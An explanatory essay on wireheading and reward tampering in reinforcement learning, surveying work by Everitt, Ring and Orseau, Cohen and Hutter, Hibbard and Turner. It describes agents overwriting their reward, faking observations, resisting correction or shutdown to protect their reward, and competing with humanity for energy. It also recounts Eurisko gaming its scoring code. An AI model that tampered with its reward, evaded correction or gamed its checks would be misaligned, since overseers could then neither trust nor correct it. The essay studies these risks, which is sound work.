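# Wireheading and reward-seeking: why agents that can stimulate their own reward may not maximise pleasure

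## What wireheading is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Wireheading means acting directly on one's own reward signal, or on whatever feeds that signal, instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. The agent may be a rat with an electrode in its brain, a person with the same kind of implant, or a computer program that can edit its own score. The introductory site AISafety.info illustrates the idea with an imaginary counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. In wireheading, someone or something turns the counter up directly while the agent's goals in the world stay unmet.

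If reward drives an agent, and the agent can produce the reward itself, why would it do anything else? According to *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational course for anything that maximises reward. Yet most animals and people don't live this way. The essayist Brian Tomasik asks whether natural selection alone explains this, since an animal absorbed in faking its own reward signals leaves fewer descendants, or whether wireheading would be uncommon even among newly made agents. Tomasik suspects that it may be, but isn't confident. The answer depends heavily on what it means for reward to "drive" an agent, and explaining that requires some terms.

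### The loop of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Take a cleaning robot whose designer wants a clean house and so gives it one point for each room it cleans. The *state* includes which rooms are dirty, where the robot is, and how much battery it has left. The robot takes an *action*, such as moving or vacuuming. Each action changes the state, and the robot then receives a 1 if a room has just become clean and a 0 otherwise. This number is the *reward signal*, which a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to it. In an animal, the reward signal is a neural event.

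As the loop turns, the robot acquires a *policy*, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Many learning systems also acquire estimates of *value*, meaning how much future reward a state or action leads to. Standing at the door of a dirty room earns nothing, but its value is high, because a point is only a few actions away. In symbols, the value of a state s under a given policy is

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

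where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on; E is the average over everything that might happen; and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. With γ at 0.9, a point that arrives on the fourth step adds 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The textbook picture treats reward as something that arrives from an environment outside the agent, so it leaves out actions that change the reward directly. If the robot's points are stored in a memory cell inside the robot, and one of its available actions writes to that cell, it can raise its score without cleaning. Cleaning six rooms would earn it six points, but overwriting the cell could give it a million while the house stayed as dirty as before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with the machinery that implements its reward and assign itself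 a high score "by fiat".

The robot might not do this, even if it would score higher by doing it. If it has never written to the cell, it has no experience from which to learn that action's value. But a robot that plans ahead with an accurate model of its own hardware could work out the value without trying the action.

### How the word reached AI

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain regions of a rat's brain could act as a reward, and that rats would press a lever to get it. *Self-stimulation* is when an animal or person triggers electrical (or, in later work, optical) stimulation of its own brain. Popular retellings, including AISafety.info's, add that some rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst, but this is disputed.

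The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". A detective, Gil Hamilton, finds an old friend starved to death in an armchair, grinning, with a small black cylinder on top of his head and a cord running from it to the wall socket. The extract in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* calls the cylinder "a droud, a current addict's transformer". Hamilton doubts that his friend would have chosen this, a doubt that is central to the plot and similar to the puzzle above. In Niven's fiction "wirehead" is the ordinary name for a current addict, according to the fan-run Larry Niven Wiki, and readers usually credit Niven with the term. In programmers' slang, a wirehead is a hardware hacker or an expert in local networks,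 according to the Jargon File, which suggests that the science-fiction sense came first.

AI researchers then applied the idea to programs that take control of their own reward. *AIXIjs* cites Steve Omohundro's work on the problem from as early as 2008, and by 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the failure as "often called" wireheading. The term has been used loosely. The Next Web (2021) applied it to a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the course. Most of the technical definitions would exclude that case because the program did not tamper with its scoring system.

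### Signal, purpose, goal and pleasure

"Reward" in loose talk can refer to any of four things.

"Reward" can mean the signal itself, which is the number on the robot's counter. It can also mean what the designer meant the number to measure, which is clean rooms. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates the difference with a game of chess. A judge looks at the board and issues a verdict: 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost, 0 otherwise. The agent receives only the number its sensor reports, which normally matches the verdict but need not. If one of the agent's moves alters the sensor so that it always reports 1, the agent receives 1 even when it loses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between "intended" and "observed" reward.

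An agent's goals are the outcomes its choices actually steer towards. Training with one point per room might produce a robot that steers towards clean floors, high counter readings, or the sight of a full dust bag. These three robots would behave alike on an ordinary day, but their behaviour would differ once the counter became editable. So "its goal is reward" is a hypothesis about a trained robot, even if it was trained with reward. This is easy to miss because part of the literature assumes that the agent optimises reward. Everitt and colleagues, for example, stipulate that "any agent that optimizes a (cumulative) reward signal is an RL agent". That definition is suitable for a theorem, but it leaves open which real learners the theorem describes.

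The last term is felt pleasure, which applies literally only to animals and people. A robot's reward is a number in memory, and the definition of reward doesn't settle whether any machine feels anything. Even in animals, the reward signal is distinct from the feeling, and psychologists separate *wanting*, the pull towards an outcome, from *liking*, the pleasure when it arrives. Someone who keeps scrolling through a phone for an hour without enjoying it is experiencing wanting with little liking. Picturing reward as a counter of how satisfied the agent is can be handy, but it treats the signal and the feeling as the same thing.

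### Wireheading as a kind of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the broader term for scoring well on a flawed reward without doing what the designer wanted. The boat race is an example, because the agent earned its points under the rules of the game, but those rules were a poor stand-in for racing. In wireheading, the agent alters the reward channel itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement.

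The border between ordinary reward hacking and input tampering is not always clear. The same paper's example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. But Everitt and colleagues count an agent as tampering with its inputs when it changes the relation between the relevant facts and the reward function's inputs beyond the range the designer intended. By this definition, a robot that puts a picture in front of the camera is tampering, while one that turns its head is not. What the gripper did seems closer to using the picture than to turning the head.

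The essay "Defining AI wireheading" tests the same boundary with a series of cases, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020). An AI that controls the weather receives reward for raising air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, modify the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. The essay classifies all of these as clearly wireheading. If the AI instead fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the essay calls this a failure of alignment, but not obviously wireheading. The difference seems to be that in the last case the atmospheric pressure really has gone up. Under the domes, each barometer correctly measures the air around it, but its readings no longer track the pressure of the atmosphere,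 which it was meant to measure.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses "wireheading" more narrowly, for an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function, and uses "reward tampering" as the general term. It gives separate names to influencing the users who train a reward function and to manipulating the function's inputs. The wider sense of "wireheading", which covers all three, is better for comparisons with animals, because a rat with an electrode does not rewrite source code.

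*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the most detailed list of the possibilities. It begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that sits outside its world. AIXI sends actions into the world and receives observations and rewards from it, but cannot alter its own parts. The paper then moves those parts into the world one at a time, where the agent's actions can reach them, and each move gives the agent something new to tamper with. The list below applies this to the cleaning robot.

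| Part altered | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Writes a huge number over its points |
| Reward function | Rewrites the scoring rule so that every state of the house earns the maximum |
| Observation | Replaces the incoming camera image with a picture of a spotless room |
| Observation function | Changes the camera software so that every room, however dirty, registers as spotless |
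| Belief | Edits the stored estimate of how clean the house is |
| Belief-updating rule | Rewrites the routine so that any evidence counts as evidence of a clean house |

Which of these increases the robot's reward depends on what the reward is a function of. If reward depended directly on the true state of the house, faking camera images would not increase it. But real reward functions have to work from observations, so a robot that loses points whenever it sees dirt can do better by closing its eyes. In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that designers attach reward to the agent's model of the world instead. A sensible robot would not believe the dirt had gone just because it had closed its eyes. But the model is also stored in memory, where it could be altered, so the table includes the last two rows. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning agent that reasons flawlessly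 from evidence but still has a motive to overwrite the belief stored in its memory with the most rewarding one. They do not settle whether flawless reasoning would rule this out.

They also tested the first four rows in simulation. Their agents searched square grids, from 7 to 20 tiles on a side, for a hidden reward dispenser. Each grid had one blue tile, and stepping on it triggered one kind of tampering with the agent. In the reward-signal version, it raised every later reward to roughly 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead wireheaded consistently, while agents with less computing power sometimes failed to. This confirms that a planner built to maximise reward will take such an opportunity once it finds one. But because the experimenters placed the tile there and built the planner to maximise reward, the result doesn't show how often other kinds of learner would do the same.

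Majha and colleagues formally define an agent that can reach its own parts as "wirehead-vulnerable" if it would behave differently from one that cannot. This would also cover a robot that recalibrates its own faulty camera and cleans better as a result, and they concede that the definition may include some desirable self-corrections. They conjecture that every misalignment between designer and agent is either wireheading or "specification gaming", their name for exploiting a flaw in the reward function as written. Under this scheme, the carbon dioxide case would be specification gaming.

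### Maximisers, satisficers, set points and attractors

The remark that wireheading is rational "almost by definition" applies to a *maximiser*, an agent that always prefers more of one quantity, like an arcade player who wants a higher score no matter how many points they already have. A *satisficer* stops seeking more of something once it has enough, like a driver who takes the first parking space within a short walk of the shop. A maximiser that stops because continuing is too expensive can be mistaken for a satisficer. If the driver stopped looking only to save petrol, they would start again if petrol became free, whereas a satisficer would stay parked.

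Bodies regulate many of their needs around a *set point*, the level at which a need counts as met, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. *Homeostatic reward* defines reward as the fall in the total distance of an agent's needs from their set points. Suppose someone is half a litre short of water, has no other needs, and drinks glasses of 0.3 litres. The first glass cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.2, for a reward of 0.3. The second overshoots the set point by 0.1, so the reward is only 0.1. A third increases the distance to 0.4, for a reward of −0.3.

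An *attractor* is a state that a system moves towards from nearby states and tends to stay in. A light switch has two, on and off. If you push the switch partway and let go, it snaps to one or the other. The positions from which it snaps to "on" make up that attractor's *basin of attraction*. Behaviour can follow a similar pattern. A person absorbed in a novel keeps reading while slightly hungry. When they get hungry enough, they stop to eat, and they usually finish the meal even though the first few bites have already made them less hungry than when they stopped reading.

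## The argument that an ideal reward maximiser takes over its own reward

The case for expecting wireheading rests on four premises:

1. The agent picks whichever plan has the highest expected future reward.
2. It has an accurate model of the world, and the model includes the channel through which its own reward arrives.
3. Some sequence of actions open to the agent would alter that channel.
4. Altering the channel costs less reward than it brings in.

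If all four conditions hold, the agent wireheads. This can happen even if the agent works properly and was trained well, and even if its reward had matched the designer's wishes perfectly until then.

Take the cleaning robot again, with γ at 0.9. Suppose the house keeps getting dirty, so that the robot can clean one room per step for ever. Honest work is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Alternatively, the robot can spend three steps getting at the memory cell that stores its points. It earns nothing during those steps, but afterwards the cell pays 10 per step for ever. That plan is worth

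0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × (10 + 9 + 8.1 + …) = 0.729 × 100 = 72.9

Tampering is worth so much more than cleaning that the robot would still tamper if doing so took 21 steps without reward, or if the cell gave a reward of only 1.4 per step. It would also tamper with a one-in-seven chance of success, even if failure meant permanent shutdown. A sufficiently impatient robot would clean instead. With γ at 0.4, cleaning is worth about 1.67 and tampering about 1.07.

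*AIXIjs* demonstrates this with a simulated agent that searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward, planning six steps ahead. The maze also has a blue tile, like one that Majha and colleagues used, that raises every later reward to a huge number. At first the agent looks for the dispenser, as its designer would want. Once the blue tile is within six steps, the agent goes straight there and then does nothing useful, because every action gives the same huge reward. Its motive was the same throughout, and it behaved well at first only because the blue tile was beyond its planning horizon. Good behaviour from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of what it will do with a longer horizon.

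### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked whether it would help to give the agent some goal other than reward. They imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. Until the agent intervenes, the box passes everything through unchanged.

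They considered four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI and differing mainly in what they value. The reward-driven agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a constant 1. It may not be sure that the box exists. If it gives the box a probability P, and honest work pays r on average, then it will use the box at the latest once

P > 1/(2 − r)

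An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from the real task will switch to taking over its reward by the time it is two-thirds sure, while one that averages 0.9 may not switch until it is about 91% sure. Success at the real task therefore delays the switch, but doesn't prevent it if exploration keeps making the agent more sure.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the score. Since the condition refers only to observations, the agent can meet it by faking them. If the real route takes ten steps and a fake takes three, the agent will choose the fake as long as it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it guesses its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless run of zeros.

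Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It values observations that eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best design for a general AI. But it's hard to see how a designer would get an agent that cares only about learning to do practical work, such as cleaning a house.

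They then made the agents mortal by letting the world read and overwrite their code. In a simplified case, the reward-driven agent either remains itself or turns into a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0 for ever. While it remains itself, it can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. They define an agent whose sole task is to survive in the same way, so the two agents have the same best policy.

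Unlike Niven's current addict, who starved in an armchair, a wireheaded agent that plans ahead will work to protect its reward. It can still see threats coming, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and not its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe of the world, so they can no longer see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for safety before using the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and the extension from the simplified case to real-world agents is a conjecture.

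### Can reward tell an agent what the goal is?

A designer might answer that reward was only meant as a message telling the agent what the goal is, not as the goal itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this fails because the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can hypothesise that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far.

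To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent slips a piece of paper with a different number on it between the camera and the box. The reward matches the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. No such experiment could refute the hypothesis about the camera, because the agent's reward is always the number the camera sees. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

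In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts proposed that the designer could prevent this by staging the paper trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designer would need a way to mark the rewards as invalid, such as pressing a button. The camera hypothesis could then still fit the training data if it were amended slightly, so that reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Cohen acknowledged that enough amendments might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like someone to look into this.

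An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 for ever always has some remaining risk to reduce, from asteroids or from people who might interfere, and reducing it takes energy. Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen says in the interview that the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory and stop there, because it would foresee people shutting it down the next day. This conclusion is close to Ring and Orseau's survival agent, though Cohen and colleagues reach it by considering what an agent can learn about its goal.

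The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what earns points in each one. The assumption seems right for that kind of task, but it doesn't establish that agents trained in other ways pursue reward at all, which is a separate dispute.

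The agent must also understand the value of information and act on it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't. It judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts. If one such hypothesis is that reward depends on satisfying the operators, the agent judges tampering to be bad and never runs the experiment that would have shown otherwise.

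The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen concedes that a chess program probably would, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory involving a planet, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records who won. The second theory adds little complexity for an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers and cameras. The assumption therefore looks more plausible for the general systems that worry Cohen than for narrow ones.

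The experiment must also require the agent to give up little reward. This is less likely for a short-sighted agent, such as the robot with γ at 0.4. Cohen also assumes that an agent with enough options can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out, and that an advanced agent will beat weaker opponents if winning is possible. Physical containment might make the first of these assumptions false by limiting the agent's options. One of Cohen's designs seals the agent in a room with a human operator until the task is over.

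Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to this argument would break at least one of the argument's assumptions, and says that the figure is deliberately generous to optimists. The estimate is a personal judgement that depends largely on how learning systems generalise, which the thought experiment can't determine.

### Judging plans by present goals

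The usual reply rejects the premise that the agent wants reward. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes at length a version by Steve Omohundro. Imagine a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible, and which uses a counter only to record its wins. When it considers adding to the counter directly, its model of the world predicts that it would then spend its time incrementing a number and winning no games, so it rejects the plan.

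The robot's sum comes out differently if the robot counts rooms instead of points:

| Plan | Value in points | Value in rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean one room per step | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper for three steps, then collect 10 points per step | 72.9 | 0 |

The value of zero assumes that the robot stops cleaning once it receives points regardless of what it does. Even if it resumed cleaning after tampering, the plan would be worth only 7.29 rooms, because of the three lost steps. The robot can predict that tampering would bring in 72.9 points, but it doesn't value points.

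Hibbard makes the same argument about methamphetamine in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). Hibbard cares about health and family now and expects that addiction would destroy the motive to care about them, which is a reason to avoid the drug however satisfied the future addict might be.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this into a design for artificial agents. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes according to how much the agent wants them. Hibbard's agent calculates utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, and then it scores the state of affairs that the model describes. Because the agent can't see everything, it averages over the possibilities:

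u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is its model, and z is one course of events that could have produced its observations. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the kitchen is clean, and a clean kitchen scores 1 and a dirty one 0. The kitchen then contributes 0.95, even if the camera is facing a wall. Hibbard's example involves pet dogs that are out of sight and, Hibbard believes, resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Hibbard cares about their happiness and estimates it using a mental model.

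The design deals with the delusion box by including the robot's actions in its history along with its observations. If the robot programs the box to show a spotless kitchen, a good model of that history does not treat the image as evidence about the kitchen. A utility function based only on observations would not discount the image, so Hibbard insists on including actions.

A robot might leave its senses alone and still rewrite the rule that scores what it finds. The reward-tampering work by Everitt and colleagues addresses this with *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. A standard agent scores each future state by whichever reward function will be in force when that state arrives, so it gains by installing a more generous one. The modified agent scores all future states by the function in force now:

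standard: R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

current-function: R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

S is the state at each step, and Θ is the settings of the reward function. Under the second formula, installing a function tomorrow that gives higher rewards does not raise the score the agent calculates today.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change which objects are rewarded by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent uses these tiles to make both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects them all.

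There are two versions of the current-function agent. The first takes into account that its future self will follow whatever reward function is in place at the time, so it avoids both the user and the settings, and gathers rocks. The second plans as if its future self would keep following today's function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. After the user corrects it, it gathers diamonds.

The first version refuses both wireheading and correction because either would lead its future self to stop pursuing what it values now. This resistance is useful if the goal is right but dangerous otherwise. The second version accepts correction but has no motive to protect its reward function from accidents. In value reinforcement learning, proposed in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent instead treats reward as evidence about a goal it has yet to learn.

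The reply has some mathematical support. Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, at least one optimal policy leaves the agent's utility function unchanged. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened this result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) by defining agents whose optimal policies are all essentially non-modifying. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

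### What the reply assumes

Judging actions by its present goals doesn't stop an agent from tampering if its present goal is a high reading on the counter. A robot with that goal will calculate 72.9 and tamper. Tomasik (2014) suggests that the difference between wireheading and non-wireheading agents is roughly whether they evaluate utility after an action or before it. This distinction covers an agent that would rewrite its utility function to approve of whatever it had just done. But timing alone isn't enough, because an agent can decide in advance, with its goals intact, that it wants a bigger number.

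So the goal has to be about the world, and someone has to specify it. In Hibbard's method, the designer must describe a clean room before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description matches something in the model later. If it matches nothing, the agent fails. Hibbard showed that the method avoids the delusion box in two simple examples, but didn't prove this for a broad class of agents.

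The agent's model must also be accurate. Hibbard answers that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is partly right, but a robot could be excellent at recognising household objects and still be wrong about what a change to its own code would do, since it has had much less practice with that.

Everitt and colleagues list some less obvious conditions. For the agent that foresees its own changes of mind, the reward function must not affect the world directly, or the agent might alter it to convince others that it will cooperate. The function also must not carry information about what will happen next, because the agent might then tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction. Finally, the function must score the state of the world, not its own future settings.

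The larger objection in Cohen's essay is that an agent with a fixed reward function still has to feed that function observations, and it could take over whatever produces them. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem with its own solution, but Cohen argues that their solution works only in a known environment, which would require giving the agent a perfect model of the world. Cohen accepts that the magic-box argument would not apply to an agent whose goals were written in directly rather than inferred from reward. The disagreement is about whether anyone could write such goals into an agent that has to learn about the real world as it goes.

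### Yampolskiy's doubts and Tomasik's expectations

Yampolskiy writes that most researchers had come to believe a sufficiently advanced agent would refuse to wirehead. He thinks this overlooks how hard it is to predict the effects of self-modification. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, so even if it judged such changes correctly 99% of the time, Yampolskiy expects it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

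That calculation is too pessimistic. Most decisions aren't about self-modification, many mistakes would be harmless or easy to reverse, and an agent that knew it was fallible could leave its goals alone by default. But a machine that improves itself has to accept some changes. If it made a hundred important changes, each with an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goals, it would have only about a 37% chance of keeping its goals intact.

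Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might decide that its real aim was to fulfil goals of any kind, and so switch to easier ones. This is less convincing, because the robot that counts rooms has no such general aim. Switching to an easier goal would leave fewer rooms clean, which is worse by its current standard. The worry would apply to an agent that valued the feeling or the record of success, but the reply already excludes that case.

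Tomasik expects wireheading to be uncommon because most agents fall into one of two groups. Simple learners don't understand their own reward systems well enough to tamper with them, though they may stumble on something similar and get stuck, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Sophisticated agents with goals about the world understand how to wirehead, but can see that it would defeat those goals. Beliefs are also hard to fake on purpose. An animal fleeing a predator, for example, can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach. Tomasik would build the same barrier into AI systems by preventing the part that chooses actions from interfering with the part that forms beliefs.

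This leaves out the agent the argument began with, a sophisticated one that wants reward itself. Tomasik calls the case speculative, and mentions having heard of real AI systems that wireheaded.

One candidate is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. According to Yampolskiy, one of those rules earned a very high rating by finding other highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those responsible for them. On some nights, Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Eurisko was hardly a sophisticated agent with an accurate model of itself, but it could find these exploits by trying out changes to the code that scored it. Lenat responded by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

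## What training on reward leaves an agent seeking

Eurisko found its exploits by trial and error rather than by planning. Most systems trained on reward acquire their habits in roughly this way, so what they end up seeking depends on what they happened to do in training as well as on what would have scored highest.

### One press of the lever

Imagine a machine with two options. It can work, which pays 1, or press a lever that feeds its reward counter directly, which pays 10. It keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and chooses the higher. After each choice, it moves that option's estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

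new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. To keep the sums short, this machine ignores later rewards.

After plenty of practice, the machine's value for work is 1. Its value for the lever is still the initial 0, because it has never touched the lever. So it works and receives a reward of 1, which equals its value for work. The bracket is then zero and nothing changes, which can continue for a million steps. The lever would give ten times as much reward, but the formula updates only the value of the option the machine has chosen, so the machine never learns to seek the lever.

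Then one day the machine bumps into the lever. With α at 0.5, the lever's value rises from 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is more than 1, so after a single accident the machine keeps pressing, and the value climbs to 7.5 and then 8.75. With α at 0.05, the machine learns more slowly. The first accidental press raises the lever's value only to 0.5, so the machine goes back to work. A second accident raises it to 0.975, and a third raises it to 1.43, after which the machine keeps pressing.

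The likelihood of such accidents depends on how many actions the tampering takes. Many learning programs sometimes act at random to explore. If the machine picks at random on 1% of its steps, and half of those picks land on the lever, it will probably press the lever within 139 steps, and its chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps is under 1%. But real tampering usually takes more than one action. If it took ten particular actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, even a machine that always acted at random would succeed only about once in a million attempts.

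Large neural networks usually learn by a different rule. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing from a table of values. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, works like this:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The probability that the policy takes action a in state s is π(a | s), and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline, roughly the usual reward. An action followed by more reward than usual therefore becomes more likely, and the update strengthens whatever computation in the network produced it.

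The action in this formula is always one the agent took. Reward is only a multiplier that sets the size and sign of the adjustment. The rule works just as well if nothing inside the network represents reward.

### Turner's case against the reward-maximising picture

The alignment researcher Alex Turner built an influential argument on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. He predicts that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not produce agents whose main aim is reward.

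In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is presumably processing the rubbish, the bin and its own movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the AI discovers that the button triggers these updates. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it press more in future, but nothing it has learned makes that outcome attractive, so it has no reason to seize the button. Thoughts about obtaining reward have never led to its rewards, so training has never strengthened them. Turner sees no more reason to expect such thoughts early in training than to expect an AI that tidies a blue room to start thinking about how to get blue walls.

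Convergence theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, some reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that these conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, every learner would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

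Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that care mainly about doing so. Moreover, if reward in training comes exactly when the agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

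This is right, but it shows only that the three aims do equally well in training, not how training selects among them. Turner mentions one way training could favour reward. If an agent trains on many kinds of task, each kind strengthens its own habits, such as maze-solving or sonnet-writing, but every task could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward.

Turner expects ordinary aims to form first. An agent that already wants rubbish in bins can foresee that pressing its reward button would change what it wants, so it doesn't press it, much as Omohundro's chess machine left its counter alone. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. People still care about reward, though. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, but predicts that the desire for reward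 will be a secondary motive.

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. Model-free methods learn without using a model of the world to predict where actions would lead. Even with these methods, an agent that presses the button by accident early in training will become more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

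The original essay also left open what happens when the network starts out as a language model. Such a network has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so it may already have thoughts about them that reward training can strengthen. By 2025 Turner accepted that training chatbots on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts.

### Wireheading without caring about reward

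One reply is that wireheading remains likely even though trained policies needn't care about reward. When an agent's hardware is part of its world, "reward" could mean the number in a memory cell, the signal on the wire leading to it, or the state of a particular transistor. A policy can aim only at facts like these. Some policies aim at a clean house and others at a large number in the cell, and those that aim at the number get more reward. A powerful enough search through possible policies should therefore tend to find the ones that aim at the number. On this view, the likelihood of wireheading depends on how powerful the search is, how difficult wireheading is, and which kinds of policy the network learns most readily.

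Whether an agent learns to press the lever depends heavily on how well its learning system searches. Suppose a policy presses the lever with a probability of one in a million. Averaged over every possible run, REINFORCE pushes this policy towards the lever with a strength of roughly one millionth of the extra reward of 9. But a run of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no press, and then REINFORCE gets no information about the lever's reward. A learning system that used a model of the world to choose informative experiments would find the lever much sooner.

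Another reply is that a model-free learning rule, which doesn't plan, can produce a network that does. Suppose a game has two sides, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the sides occasionally swap. REINFORCE can teach a simple network with no inputs to choose left. After a swap, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A network with memory, whose inputs include its past choices and their rewards, learns to track reward. After a swap, it chooses the old side perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches, even if its weights are frozen.

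This refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce reward-trackers. It is a weaker argument for wireheading, because this network can make only two moves. It would stay with a side that fed it false 1s, but it wouldn't search for a way to tamper with its reward. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted value, but it considers only legal moves in the game. An agent whose plans can include its own hardware is a harder case.

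### Byrnes on agents that plan

Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, considers such agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). A *model-based* agent learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. It learns how rewarding a situation is by experiencing it, and can't query its reward function about hypothetical cases. It therefore has to compare plans using values it has already learned.

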